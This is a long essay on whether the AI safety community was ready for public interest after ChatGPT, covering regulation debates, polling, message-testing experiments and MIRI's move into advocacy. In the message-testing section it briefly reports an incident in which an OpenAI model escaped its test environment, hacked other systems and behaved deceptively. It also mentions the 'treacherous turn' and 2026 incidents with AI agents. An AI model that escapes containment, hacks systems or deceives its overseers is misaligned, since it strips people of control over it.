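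Distrust of governments went beyond this one objection. Yudkowsky had long doubted that civilisation would handle the problem. Even Luke Muehlhauser, MIRI's former director, who went on to lead Open Philanthropy's work on AI governance, prefaced a 2023 list of proposed AI regulations by saying that he thought the US generally over-regulates. Grace observed on Hear This Idea that people who called AI too valuable to stop were often the same ones who complained that the Food and Drug Administration blocked valuable medicines over tiny risks. Both beliefs could be true, since a government might delay harmless products and still fail to stop dangerous ones. But by 2022 the largest AI models, like new medicines, came from a few big companies, which even a mediocre regulator could have targeted fairly easily.

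The last objection was that advocating regulation would make enemies of AI researchers. The alignment researcher Steven Byrnes expected an attempt at regulation to fail, because nearly everyone likes technology that creates jobs and cures diseases. He thought it would also lead AI researchers to see safety people as "enemies, morons, weirdos, Luddites, whatever". Grace replied that AI researchers did not want to destroy the world either, and that the typical one in her surveys gave AI a 5 to 10 per cent chance of causing human extinction. She rejected the idea that campaigning for caution betrayed friends, since nobody has a right to endanger the world undisturbed. This answers the charge of betrayal better than the practical worry about making enemies, and she accepted that AI researchers might retaliate. Her better answer to the practical worry was that many people outside the AI safety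 community also had a stake in the outcome and had no friendships with AI researchers to lose.

### What delay might make worse

Rohin Shah, by then at DeepMind, gave the most serious reply to Grace's essay. He thought a slowdown could build up an "overhang", a stock of better chips and algorithms that developers would all start using at once when the restrictions ended. Suppose computing power per dollar doubles every two years, and new methods each year halve the computing needed for a given result. After a five-year pause, the same money would buy nearly six times as much computing, and each unit would do 32 times as much, so a company's first new model could match one built before the pause on about 180 times the budget. Safety researchers would have no chance to study the models in between, and a badly aligned AI could take over more easily.

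He also expected restrictions to fall mostly on careful companies. If the public demanded limits on companies that were trying to build AGI, the limits might bind those with safety teams and miss those that scoffed at the idea and said they were only making powerful tools. He added that his own time seemed better spent making AI safe than preventing it.

A year later, Grace's colleague Jeffrey Heninger looked for historical cases in AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* (2023). He reports checking several hundred graphs for a steady trend, an outside interruption and then a rapid catch-up. The closest match was the land speed record. The Second World War halted progress in 1939 while engineers kept improving aircraft engines. In 1963 somebody put a jet engine in a car, and the record rose sharply for two years but did not quite return to its old trend.

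Heninger suggests that overhangs are rare because governments seldom lift a ban completely, investors and talented people leave an industry that might face another one, and chip makers have less reason to improve chips if their AI customers can't use them. He still considers an overhang plausible, but not the most likely result of a pause. His search is only partly reassuring, because few of the technologies he looked at had gone through anything like a clean, temporary ban, so there were few chances for an overhang to appear. If bans tend to become permanent, overhangs are less of a concern, but a ban could also keep safe AI from ever arriving.

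On careful companies, Grace replied that good intentions are worth very little if nobody knows how to control the machine. She also thought a long pause would be much better than a short one that only erased the leader's lead. The wording of a law also matters, because a limit on how much computing anyone may use in a training run applies whether the company calls its product AGI or a tool, though it does not bind foreign companies. Shah's objection is therefore a good argument against a vague public demand for caution, and a fairly good argument for drafting a precise one in advance.

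### What the funder would pay for

Muehlhauser's 2020 review of Open Philanthropy's grants on AI governance began with an example of excellent preparation. As the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, two foundations paid for a task force on what would happen to its 27,000 nuclear weapons. Ash Carter, a co-author of the resulting report, briefed Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar, then helped draft their bill. By 2013 the programme it created had dismantled more than 7,600 warheads.

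AI governance had no such bill. In *Our AI Governance Grantmaking So Far*, Muehlhauser explains that Open Philanthropy did not know which policies would help. Tighter regulation in America and Europe might reduce the risk, or it might let countries with lower safety standards take the lead. He calls this doubt about whether success would do good or harm "sign uncertainty", and it quickly makes a grant look unattractive. In his example, a grant with a 40 per cent chance of doing 100 units of good is worth 40 units on average. If a quarter of that chance is instead a chance of doing 100 units of harm, the average falls to 20. He confirms in a footnote that Open Philanthropy had no concrete list of policy goals because its expectations were still changing.

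By 2021 Muehlhauser had spent hundreds of hours discussing possible goals with other experienced people, and they still disagreed about whether faster or slower AI progress was safer. He advised newcomers to build skills and credibility for later, when the important decisions would come. A policy specialist replied that hardly anyone was working on setting goals, and that several research institutes had each said this work was badly needed but was someone else's job. Muehlhauser answered that people had done a fair amount of it in private but had usually failed to convince anyone who did not already agree.

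*Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*, a later account by the funder Coefficient Giving, says the field was so new when the funder started that there "weren't many obvious interventions" to make. That is a reasonable excuse for 2016 but a weak one for 2022, when there were plenty of raw ideas. Between mid-2022 and early 2023 Abi Olvera, working with the think tank Rethink Priorities, collected 443 policy ideas for reducing catastrophic risk from AI, many of them from private Google Docs. The community therefore had a database of possible demands a few months before reporters began calling. But Olvera had rated most of the ideas quickly and alone, and she restricted access to people working in the field. She also asked them not to describe the contents in the mainstream media, partly because outsiders might act on ideas that the community itself disliked.

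In April 2023 Muehlhauser published twelve policy ideas of his own for the US government, including tracking advanced chips, licensing large computing clusters and the most capable models, requiring outside safety tests, and making sure somebody could switch off a data centre quickly. As far as he knew, nobody had worked out any of them in enough detail to put into effect immediately, though experts had begun drafting. The economist Tyler Cowen complained that one idea, for security features built into chips, sounded like "a complete surveillance society". A campaigner would have wanted to hear that objection in 2018, while there was time to change the proposal or answer it.

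### What American charities may ask for

Tax law is a possible explanation for some of this reticence. Many of the American organisations were charities under section 501(c)(3) of the tax code. Such charities may not make attempts to influence legislation a "substantial part" of their activities, and may not support or oppose candidates for office at all.

Because "substantial" is vague, most charities can choose a spending test instead. Each year they may then spend on lobbying:

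- 20 per cent of the first $500,000 of their spending on charitable purposes
- 15 per cent of the next $500,000
- 10 per cent of the next $500,000
- 5 per cent of the rest, up to a total lobbying budget of $1 million

An organization can spend no more than a quarter of this allowance on urging the public to press legislators about specific legislation. If all $7.4 million of MIRI's 2020 spending counted under this test, MIRI could have spent $520,000 on lobbying, including up to $130,000 on such appeals to the public.

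Most of what Ras1513 found missing does not count as lobbying. A charity may tell the public that AI could kill everyone, train spokespeople, test messages and publish non-partisan studies of possible laws without using any of its lobbying allowance. It may also ask a government agency to write a new regulation, because the limits apply only to lobbying on legislation. Private foundations face stricter rules and cannot earmark grants for lobbying, but they can give general support to a charity that does some. A donor who wanted more lobbying could have funded a 501(c)(4) non-profit, which may lobby without a fixed limit, though gifts to it are not tax-deductible. The law may have made some boards nervous, but it explains very little of why no demand was ready, and Grace did not list it among the reasons people gave her.

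### Is buying time a plan?

One commenter who answered Ras1513 in July 2023 thought other preparation was pointless without policy demands. The commenter argued that convincing people of the danger is not enough, because they then have to do something useful, and nobody had a good plan for dealing with AI risk.

Ras1513 replied that MIRI could have done something useful without knowing the perfect thing to do. It could have set up a policy group in Washington years earlier, ready to push for regulation of training runs or chip production when the chance came. Ras1513 argued that neither kind of regulation would have solved alignment, but both would probably have gained time. The other commenter objected that OpenAI had also been somebody's plan and had sped AI up, and that people would not rally behind a delay that ended with everyone dying a year or two later.

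The commenter's warning about OpenAI is fair, but the rest of the comment sets too high a standard. Hardly any successful campaign begins with a complete solution, and anyone who wants researchers to solve alignment should value giving them more years to try. The commenter was right that "give us more time" is a poor slogan unless the speaker can say what the time is for. The pause letter did say what the time was for, but it asked companies not to train anything "more powerful than GPT-4" and didn't explain how to measure that.

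Grace signed that letter. She told her interviewers that if you want something far from what will happen by default, it is probably better to ask for roughly that than to move towards it in small steps. The researcher who later wished for "huge asks", almost certainly Shah, had been counting on small steps. He was also the person who had warned Grace that slowing AI down might backfire, so the two might well have wanted different huge asks. To have one ready by spring 2023, the community would have needed to debate their disagreement years earlier and settle enough of it to put a demand in writing.

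## Was the public ready to listen, and would preparation have helped?

The AI safety community had some idea of what the public thought about AI well before ChatGPT, because some of its members had run a survey. In June 2018, Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe surveyed 2,000 American adults for the Center for the Governance of AI, as Dafoe's group at FHI was then called. The center published the results in January 2019. Many respondents were already uneasy about very capable machines, but on average they ranked AI low among the world's dangers.

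### What Americans thought in 2018

The polling firm YouGov interviewed 2,387 people and selected 2,000 to match the adult population in age, sex, race and education. Zhang and Dafoe asked them whether AI and robots are "technologies that require careful management", a question copied from a European Union survey. The Center for the Governance of AI's *General attitudes toward AI* reports that 82 per cent agreed and 6 per cent disagreed. The results were about the same whether the question mentioned AI, robots or both. In the European survey, 88 per cent agreed.

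That statement is hard to disagree with, so Zhang and Dafoe learned more by asking about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that do almost every economically relevant task better than the median person. About 34 per cent expected such machines to harm humanity in the long run, including 12 per cent who chose "extremely bad", an option that mentioned possible human extinction. About 26 per cent expected them to do good, and 18 per cent did not know. Building them was supported by 31 per cent and opposed by 27 per cent.

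Respondents also expected high-level machine intelligence soon. In the Center for the Governance of AI's *High-level machine intelligence*, the median respondent gave it a 54 per cent chance of arriving by 2028. The AI researchers in the 2016 survey, which used a stricter definition, did not expect even odds until 2061. The public's answer now looks like the better guess, though an expert in 2018 would probably have put it down to ignorance. But the same respondents gave high odds to global risks in general. Their answers about 15 such risks, each serious enough to affect a tenth of the world's population, implied that about eight would happen within ten years.

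So by January 2019 there was evidence against the fear that ordinary people would find superhuman AI too absurd to discuss. But the public was not alarmed. In Morning Consult's *A Perspective of Americans’ Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence* (2021), nearly half of the 2,200 adults polled thought the benefits of using more AI in everyday life outweighed the drawbacks.

### Agreeing when asked and caring unprompted

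People can agree with a pollster that something is dangerous without thinking about it again. Zhang and Dafoe's respondents placed harm from AI among the less likely and less serious of the 15 global risks. Among problems that governments and technology companies might have to manage, they ranked privacy, surveillance, cyber attacks and fake content highest. They rated a failure of critical AI systems that killed a tenth of humanity as one of the less likely problems, and as less important than machines that injure people while doing a job. Zhang and Dafoe suspect that people gave it a lower importance rating because it seemed so unlikely.

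A commenter defending the community in *Why was the AI Alignment community so unprepared for this moment* wrote that for fifteen years the average person had cared far more about the economy and health care than about AGI, and that nothing suggested this would change as suddenly as it did.

Most people were still not very worried about AI after the publicity of spring 2023. On 14 April, two weeks after the pause letter made the news, Rethink Priorities polled 2,444 US adults. It estimated that 51 per cent supported a pause on some kinds of AI research and 70 per cent supported regulation, but 72 per cent worried little or not at all about AI in daily life. In Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, 31 per cent of respondents disagreed with the extinction statement. Their most common reason, by far, was that other priorities mattered more.

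Asking about extinction without mentioning AI is a better way to find out what people care about. Since December 2022 the Existential Risk Observatory has asked Americans to list the three events most likely to cause human extinction within 100 years, and has counted everyone who names AI, robots or computers. In the first survey, when ChatGPT was a few weeks old, only 7 per cent named any of these, according to the Observatory's *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk*.

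### Could messages change minds?

In 2018, Zhang and Dafoe tested messages about an arms race with China rather than loss of control. Some respondents read a short article that quoted Hawking on using AI for everyone's good instead of destroying civilisation, but it did not change their opinions on policy. An article that quoted Musk on the risk of a catastrophic war slightly reduced support for spending more on military AI.

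In its first experiment, in December 2022, the Observatory directly tested views on extinction. It showed news articles and videos to 500 people in the United States and the Netherlands, with 50 people for each item, and asked them the same questions before and after. On average, 40 per cent of participants either added AI to their list of extinction risks or moved it up. The mean estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction within a century rose from 13.5 to 20.3 per cent. Videos had more effect than articles.

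In April 2023 the Existential Risk Observatory tested seven more items on 350 Americans for *AI x-risk in the news*. Yudkowsky's TIME article, probably the bluntest of the seven, raised readers' mean estimate by 11 points, and 48 per cent of them added AI to their lists or moved it up. A second TIME article, co-written by the Observatory's founder, Otto Barten, raised the estimate by only about 4 points. The two Fox News items moved AI up the list for about 30 per cent, perhaps because fewer participants trusted the channel. But with only 50 people per item, the true percentage for Yudkowsky's article could easily be 14 points above or below 48, so the ranking of the items is uncertain.

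These experiments also had no control group, and participants who had just read about AI killing everyone could guess the purpose of the next question. The poll in AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* had a useful safeguard against this. Each of the 500 people in its main round read one of eleven short arguments, including a dummy that claimed only that AI might contribute a lot to music production. The real arguments raised the estimated chance of disaster by 1.3 points on average. Participants rated the dummy the third most compelling argument, so it is unwise to trust people's own reports of what convinced them. In an earlier round, which printed counterarguments below the arguments, three times as many people lowered their estimates as raised them, a discouraging result for anyone preparing for a televised debate.

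*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports the most careful tests. Hoes and Gilardi ran three experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, and published their hypotheses beforehand. Some participants read five headlines about catastrophic AI, each with a short introduction, and a control group read none. In two of the experiments, the headlines raised participants' ratings of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Participants thought immediate harms such as bias, misinformation and job losses were more likely than a catastrophe, and the headlines did not consistently reduce this worry. FHI's researchers had foreseen a quarrel between AI ethics and AI safety, but these results suggest that publicity for either side's concerns would have done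 little to weaken the other's.

A long talk may change people's views more than a headline does. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience's median estimate of the risk rose from 50 per cent before a Harvard book talk to 70 per cent after it. But people who go to such a talk are hardly typical voters, as their high initial estimate shows.

None of these researchers checked weeks later whether the effects had lasted. The Existential Risk Observatory relies on earlier research into newspaper opinion pieces, which found that 15 to 20 per cent of readers change their minds and that about half of these changes last. In 2021 it placed two articles in Dutch newspapers with a claimed combined readership of 1.2 million. If every reader had seen the articles, they would have permanently changed between 90,000 and 120,000 minds, but the actual number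 would be lower because most people skip most of a newspaper.

### Extinction or jobs?

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) compared warnings about extinction with warnings about other harms. In October 2025, 1,063 Americans judged 18 messages on six themes: children, extinction, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. Each person saw four messages at a time, picked the most and least compelling, and repeated this 15 times. Messages about jobs scored highest, followed by those about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction scored in the middle, and those about extinction scored lowest overall.

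This method ranks messages against one another, so it can't show that a warning about extinction fails when people hear it alone. Someone who finds all four messages convincing still has to call one the least compelling. Two of the authors also work for the Seismic Foundation, which campaigns on near-term harms. Their favourite theme, jobs, has a weakness too. People in focus groups worried a lot about their jobs but seldom saw this as a political matter, and many thought it was up to them to retrain. Those who did turn to politics might ask for unemployment pay, which wouldn't stop anyone losing control of an AI.

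A campaigner can use both kinds of message, and the order seems to matter. In Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), small groups of conservatives and liberals listened to a script and turned a dial to show how they felt about each part. The first version of the script, from July 2026, supported its warning of catastrophe with statements by Musk, Altman and Dario Amodei. Liberals found this fairly convincing and conservatives did not.

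More details then came out about an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in which an OpenAI model had escaped from its closed test environment, hacked other systems and behaved deceptively. For the August groups, Engagious replaced the three executives with a plain account of the incident. The new script covered jobs, children and privacy first, then the incident, possible catastrophes and regulation. Participants who might earlier have dismissed the possible catastrophes as scaremongering now found them plausible. Engagious also acknowledged in the script that all this sounded like science fiction, and participants responded by bringing up *Terminator* and *2001: A Space Odyssey*. The commenter's idea of telling people that Skynet was actually happening may therefore have been a good one.

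There were only a handful of these focus groups, and Engagious had also changed other parts of the script. Still, their results add to the doubts about relying on famous names, as the extinction statement did. The argument from expert opinion did worst in the AI Impacts poll, although the Observatory thought that well-known people and professors had helped some of its news items.

Looking into this earlier would not have cost much. Wilson, in *Effective AI Outreach*, tried four short texts on 20 friends and relatives and 80 strangers, and recruiting the strangers cost $125.71. After about three minutes, 79 per cent reported being more concerned. The result is weak because Wilson had no control group and relied on asking people whether the text had changed their concern. But at the same rate per recruit, a test with a control group and 1,000 people would have cost about $1,600.

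### What the Center for AI Safety had ready

The Center for AI Safety offers a rough test of whether preparation helped, because Dan Hendrycks had turned to outreach in 2022, expecting a surge of interest. The center and its staff produced the following over the next few years:

| Work | Main audience | When it appeared |
|---|---|---|
| *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* | AI researchers | June 2022 |
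| Results of the arguments competition | People doing outreach | August 2022 |
| *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* | General readers | March 2023 |
| A newsletter | General readers | April 2023 |
| The extinction statement | Everyone | May 2023 |
| *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* | General readers and officials | June 2023 |
| A textbook on AI safety, ethics and society | Students | In print in late 2024 |

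Hendrycks argues in his paper on natural selection, which he held back until GPT-4 was out, that competition between companies will favour AIs that look after themselves, much as evolution favours selfish animals. He believed that this argument polled much better than the story of a "treacherous turn", in which an AI behaves well until it is strong enough to rebel. Another commenter asked whether he had polling numbers and who had been polled.

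He thought his first paper, written for researchers, came out about a year too early. The overview, which drew on the competition entries, came a few months too late for the first rush of reporters. He started the newsletter only in 2023 and did not claim that it showed foresight. So although he saw the surge coming, he had only part of what he wanted ready, and most others had less.

The extinction statement was not one of the projects Hendrycks had begun in 2022. David Krueger, the AI professor, proposed a single-sentence statement and helped develop it. Hendrycks told Roose that he had not wanted a long list of possible measures because it would dilute the message. The center approached people privately and verified the signatures, which avoided the problem the pause letter had when it first went online with some false ones, including one for Yann LeCun. Publishing all the names at once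 also meant that no well-known scientist had to be the first to make the statement.

The center's greatest success thus depended on a good sentence, contacts, and staff with time to collect signatures, and owed little to documents written in advance. The Future of Life Institute, which also employed people for this kind of work, dated its letter only eight days after the release of GPT-4. Both cases suggest that having people available was more useful than having a plan prepared. But two cases don't prove much, and eminent scientists also had reason to answer Hendrycks's emails because he was a respected machine learning researcher who had helped create the MMLU test.

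### Campaigners or products?

Americans are now much more worried. In AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (October 2026), 64 per cent of US adults hold that view, including majorities of both parties, while 8 per cent think AI is developing too slowly. Our World in Data's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (November 2026) compares five surveys, including a September Quinnipiac University poll in which 73 per cent were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. In AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), 86 per cent of likely voters want a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems, though the institute is an advocacy group and made respondents choose between two options.

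The Quinnipiac question named the danger. When the Observatory asked its open question again in 2026, 34 per cent named AI, which is less than half as many but nearly five times the figure for December 2022. Its five surveys give a rough idea of when awareness rose:

| Survey | Share naming AI | Some events since the previous survey |
|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | 7% | |
| April 2023 | 12% | GPT-4, the pause letter, Yudkowsky's TIME article |
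| April 2024 | 15% | The extinction statement, the first international AI safety summit |
| December 2025 | 24% | Suicides linked to chatbots, Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* |
| Later in 2026 | 34% | More capable models, a summer of incidents with AI agents |

The share rose by only three points in the year of the extinction statement and the summit, which could be chance in samples of about 300. If campaigners had caused most of the increase, one would expect a big jump that year. The share rose faster in the months after ChatGPT's release, and again during 2026. The Observatory has reason to claim credit, since it exists to inform the public, but it suggests that coverage of ChatGPT caused the first rise, and that faster progress and rogue AI agents caused the latest one. Data on internet searches also support this explanation. Trippenbach and colleagues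 found that searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low despite the letter, the statement and the summit, while searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until news of the suicides in August 2025.

Campaigners were also more active by 2026, so it is hard to separate the two causes. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that the campaign group ControlAI had started paying popular video makers to make videos about the risk. Two of these videos drew 1.6 million and 1.8 million views, while everything on the group's own channel drew about 8,000 over the same two years. Not every survey shows a dramatic change, either. The University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) surveyed 2,519 adults in October 2025 and found mixed opinions about AI, similar to those in its 2022 survey.

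However, most of the people in Engagious's August groups had never heard of the Hugging Face incident, and many were horrified when they learned of it. It changed minds because somebody described it clearly and connected it to a larger danger. After the early version of Microsoft's Bing chatbot alarmed its users in February 2023, *AI scares and changing public beliefs* recommended being ready to respond to such incidents. The best argument for preparation that the evidence supports is that, although the products caused the scares, an organisation with trained people could have made much better use of each one.

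### Would an earlier campaign have worked?

A campaign in 2018 would have found some listeners. A third of Americans already expected harm from very capable machines, and the Observatory's Dutch articles show that national newspapers would print the argument before ChatGPT. But the campaign would have lacked its most persuasive material, because no AI had yet escaped from anything. Its audience had barely used AI knowingly and would have had to trust experts about the danger, an argument that conservatives rejected in July 2026.

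People might also have tired of an early campaign. Someone who heard in 2015 that AI could kill everyone, and then saw nothing happen for seven years, might have stopped listening by the time ChatGPT appeared. They might instead have remembered the warning and taken ChatGPT more seriously. We can't tell which is more likely from experiments that end a few minutes after participants read the material. Some of the content would also have become outdated, such as any warning about a lone genius building AI in a basement.

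If the community had built a large press operation in 2022, some of the money would probably have come from FTX, and the scandal, which nobody could have planned for, would have hit the operation just before ChatGPT came out. The commenter who rejected Ras1513's premise pointed to sympathetic articles in nearly every major Western newspaper and the British government's money for AI safety, despite "the immediately-preceding public relations catastrophe of FTX". Ras1513 doubted that the public connected FTX with AI at all. The commenter agreed, but thought that journalists and officials did make the connection, and that it had damaged the community's credibility with them.

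Even a successful campaign might not have produced a law. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that when the public cares little about an issue, insiders and organised interests mostly decide it, whatever people tell pollsters. Three years after ChatGPT came out, the Observatory wrote in *24% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* that majority support for regulation aimed specifically at extinction was still unlikely. Engagious found more agreement on particular measures, such as tests by the Department of Energy and a "kill switch", which its groups supported whether or not they feared a catastrophe. That suggests a campaign could have won support for some useful laws without first convincing everyone of the worst danger, provided it had the measures written down. General agreement would not have been enough, since Zhang and Dafoe's 82 per cent had been in print for almost four years when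 ChatGPT came out, and Congress had passed no law requiring careful management of the most capable AI.

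## What do later accounts from inside the field conclude?

People in the AI safety community began judging their own record within months of the extinction statement, and they have reached very different conclusions. Nearly all of them had a stake in the answer, because they had made the decisions in question, had argued against them at the time, or were by then campaigning for something else.

### Too pessimistic about governments and the public

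In late 2023 an OpenAI employee, almost certainly Richard Ngo, wrote on LessWrong that the community's pessimists had badly underestimated what governments might do. He said he had told Yudkowsky so before ChatGPT came out. But he thought people take the risk from AI seriously roughly in proportion to how seriously they take AGI, so the wave of interest in regulation could not have come earlier. If he was right, the pessimists were correct that governments wouldn't act in 2018 but wrong to assume this would last. This mistake matters more for preparation than for campaigning, because preparation is still useful if the chance comes later.

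One person who had been pessimistic about policy from about 2018 to 2021 largely accepted the criticism. They had not known of any policies that would help, and had distrusted effective altruists who sought positions of power without knowing what to do with them. They had changed their mind mainly because new developments had changed the situation and could alarm a good number of people. They also resolved to rely less on Yudkowsky's claims about how the world works when he did not back them with a clear model. So at least some of the pessimism was Yudkowsky's opinion, which others had adopted. The same person added that governments might still do something disastrous, in which case the pessimists would look wiser.

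*Big Picture AI Safety* (McLean, 2024) reports interviews with 17 experts, who were asked, among other things, what big mistakes the community had made. Three said it had underrated both the public and government policy. Jamie Bernardi blamed a general mistrust of governments among rationalists and little faith that people could solve coordination problems. Holly Elmore, the protest organiser, suspected that technical people unconsciously wanted a technical solution because they enjoyed that kind of work. Ngo thought the community spent too much effort gathering money, influence and secrets, and would have earned more trust by explaining the risks openly.

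Only three of the 17 interviewees raised this point, while nine complained about too much abstract theory and eight about insularity. However, the conversations were open-ended and did not all cover the same topics, so the other 14 may have agreed without saying so. Ben Cottier, whom McLean counted among six critics of the community's messaging, came closest to Ras1513's complaint. He thought people should have been better prepared for AI risk going mainstream, with coherent arguments and reasonable replies to objections.

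A commenter on *What do AI safety experts believe about the big picture* complained that the 17 experts were unusually close to Open Philanthropy. If so, their criticisms carry a little more weight, because they were faulting a strategy that people close to them had funded. They disagreed on a remedy, though. Four thought some advocates sounded too extreme, while David Krueger thought people were too scared to make plain statements such as "AI might take over".

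Another reader defended the old focus on research. The reader guessed that the early rationalists were about 1.5 standard deviations below average in political skill, or below roughly 93 per cent of the population. The reader thought they would probably have failed at politics and might have produced several more events like the Puerto Rico conference, which the reader blamed for OpenAI. The number is invented, but the point is serious because clumsy outreach can be worse than none. It is a stronger argument against having mathematicians do political work in Washington than against hiring someone who was good at politics.

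### Journalists and the closed circle

The complaint about insularity had reached journalism by April 2026, when Transformer published *The AI safety movement needs normies*. The article argues that the field excluded the public by design, relying on a small group of clever people to save the world quietly, mostly through private talks with researchers, executives and officials. It grants that the secrecy "wasn't paranoid", since Bostrom's bestseller had helped to inspire OpenAI, but argues that the silence left room for industry lobbyists, populist politicians and angry individuals.

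On 10 April 2026, somebody threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's house, and police arrested a 20-year-old man who had written online about existential risk from AI. Transformer suggests that the attack may have been a foreseeable result of sounding the alarm before building a broad movement that could turn fear into political action. That may be right, but the attack, its most dramatic example, is weak evidence, because a larger campaign would also have reached more people who might turn violent. The turnout at a protest that March is better evidence that the field lacked a broad movement. The protest, held outside Anthropic's office against the AI race, drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people in a city with a long tradition of protest and growing hostility to AI companies.

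The article also shows that hiring professional communicators can go wrong. John Sherman had skills the field lacked from decades in television and video production, and he had learned about the danger from Yudkowsky's TIME article, the kind of mass outreach the field had avoided. The Center for AI Safety hired him to run its public engagement, then parted ways with him a little over two weeks later, after clips surfaced in which he told podcast listeners that the proper reaction to the AI race was to burn down the labs. Sherman said he regretted the wording. His employer evidently had not checked what he was already saying in public.

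Anton Leicht, a commentator on AI policy, argues against a popular movement. He thinks the field's best assets are its expert credibility and the public's vague support for regulation, and that a badly run campaign could ruin both. Crowds turn out over data centres and children's safety, so a movement built on those causes might drop the issue of extinction altogether. Alex McCoy, who works on building a left-wing coalition at the advocacy group Humans First, replies that Congress will legislate about AI anyway, and that whoever takes part will shape the result. Leicht's worry is reasonable for a movement started in 2026, when other groups already had their own demands, but it would have applied less to one that had started early and chosen its own demands.

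### MIRI changes its mind

Dai, in *Wei Dai's Shortform*, identifies a different early mistake. He thinks the first people to work on AI safety ignored or played down the possibility that nobody could solve alignment in time without a long pause, perhaps of several decades. People who planned for that possibility would need governments to hold AI back, and therefore voters, as well as researchers and donors. Dai complains that some now support a pause without admitting that they were wrong before, which makes it easier for others to repeat the mistake.

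MIRI was fairly open about its own change. In January 2024 its new chief executive, Malo Bourgon, announced that policy and communications would probably take priority over research. MIRI gave three reasons:

- GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were more impressive than some of its staff had expected, so there might be less time left.
- The public and policymakers had been more receptive than expected. Yudkowsky's article was the most visited page on TIME's website for a week.
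- The Overton window had moved, helped by Hinton, Bengio and the extinction statement.

Bourgon had also attended a US Senate forum on AI, which the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, opened by asking everyone for their "p(doom)", their estimate of the chance of a doomsday scenario. At the start of 2023, MIRI would not have predicted that senators would take notes on the answers.

MIRI now wanted major governments to agree to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI until people understood it far better. If governments weren't ready for that, it wanted them to build an "off switch", the legal and technical means to stop a dangerous project or the whole field later. Yudkowsky had already demanded a worldwide halt in a March 2023 TIME article, and this was now MIRI's official aim. MIRI still thought such efforts were very unlikely to succeed, but it thought every other plan it knew of was worse.

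These reasons explain why MIRI moved when it did, but they are less convincing as a defence of what it did before. The public's reaction surprised MIRI, so its earlier guess was wrong, and it had never properly tested that guess. Its talks in 2013 were meant to find donors and researchers. Zhang and Dafoe's survey, public by January 2019, found that a third of Americans expected very capable machines to do harm. The survey did not show that people would care enough to act, but it gave MIRI good reason to find out whether they would.

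Yudkowsky has also given a reason for speaking out that doesn't depend on any of this. In *A transcription of the TED talk by Eliezer Yudkowsky*, from 2023, he describes the kind of treaty he wants but says he doesn't expect it to happen and expects instead that "we all just die". But he says it is not his place to decide this for humanity to the point of "not bothering to warn anyone". If he owed people a warning in 2023, when he thought it would probably fail, he presumably owed them one in 2013 too, unless he thought a warning then would have done harm.

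Lisa Thiergart, who worked at MIRI, disagreed with the change. In a footnote to the announcement, she argued that research was still what the institute did best in the longer run. She thought the world needed philosophical arguments for the public less than it needed solid technical arguments, ideally backed by experiments, for government scientists, regulators and decision makers at AI companies. She expected more from persuading the companies and building a scientific consensus than from hoping for substantial regulation within one to three years. Her position is close to the field's older strategy. Almost three years after the announcement, no major government has agreed to a halt.

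One reader also pointed out that perhaps only 10 to 20 people had ever tried an original approach to alignment, so their failure was weak evidence that the problem was too hard. The reader compared them to physicists who spent decades looking for the ether, the substance that supposedly carried light, before Einstein's theory made it unnecessary. Another reader feared that if alignment research seemed to make progress, real or not, MIRI would lose the credibility it needed for its other warnings. Someone on MIRI's side replied that it would keep saying alignment was hard because it believed this, but would not rest its whole case on that claim.

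### What the new strategy produced

In May 2024 MIRI published a communications plan with the heading "Shut it Down". Several people had advised its communications manager, Gretta Duleba, to be more diplomatic, stay within the Overton window and save up credibility. She declined because many other groups already took that approach, and she wrote that many of their staff agreed with MIRI in private but softened the message in public. She also thought a mild warning could never justify such a drastic demand.

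The plan ruled out organising protests and building demonstrations of frightening AI. It also ruled out trying to make Yudkowsky more famous, because MIRI already depended too much on his time and energy and hoped to find another spokesperson. MIRI had come to suspect that it is easier to teach a good writer about AI risk than to teach someone who already agrees with MIRI to write well. Anyone who believed this in 2018 could have advertised for writers then. MIRI still wanted its first few recruits to have both qualities, though, and had trouble finding them.

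Howe's *MIRI Communications Team 2024 Recap* describes how slowly the work went. At the start of 2024 the team consisted of Duleba, who had been full time since September 2023, and Rob Bensinger, who had done most of the job alone since 2014. Three more people had joined by the end of April. In 2023 journalists had wanted more interviews than MIRI could supply, especially with Yudkowsky, but by 2024 demand had fallen. The new staff therefore arrived after the busiest period, which is some of the clearest evidence that the lack of preparation hurt outreach.

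Even with more staff, MIRI's team disagreed about how to communicate. Senior people knew from long experience how clever listeners go wrong with the argument, while the new writers were used to explaining difficult ideas to ordinary audiences, and each group often doubted that the other's approach would work. Duleba came to see these disagreements as a major obstacle to finishing anything, and colleagues began testing messages to settle some of them. The new website missed its planned launch in 2024. Some of the team were disappointed by how little they had published, and Howe wrote that in 2025 they meant to publish sooner, even when they were not fully satisfied with the wording.

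The largest result came in September 2025, when Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which became a New York Times bestseller. Soares toured to promote it. In February 2026 they met Senator Bernie Sanders at MIRI's offices, and in March Soares spoke at the protest outside Anthropic. MIRI had long left politics to others, and these efforts brought it real gains in attention. But its aim is an international halt, and Transformer considers a treaty fairly unattainable at present. Others in the field are not much more hopeful. *Have we already lost?* (2026) answers no, but finds the outlook much worse than in 2024, partly because of what has happened to the field's governance and policy plans.

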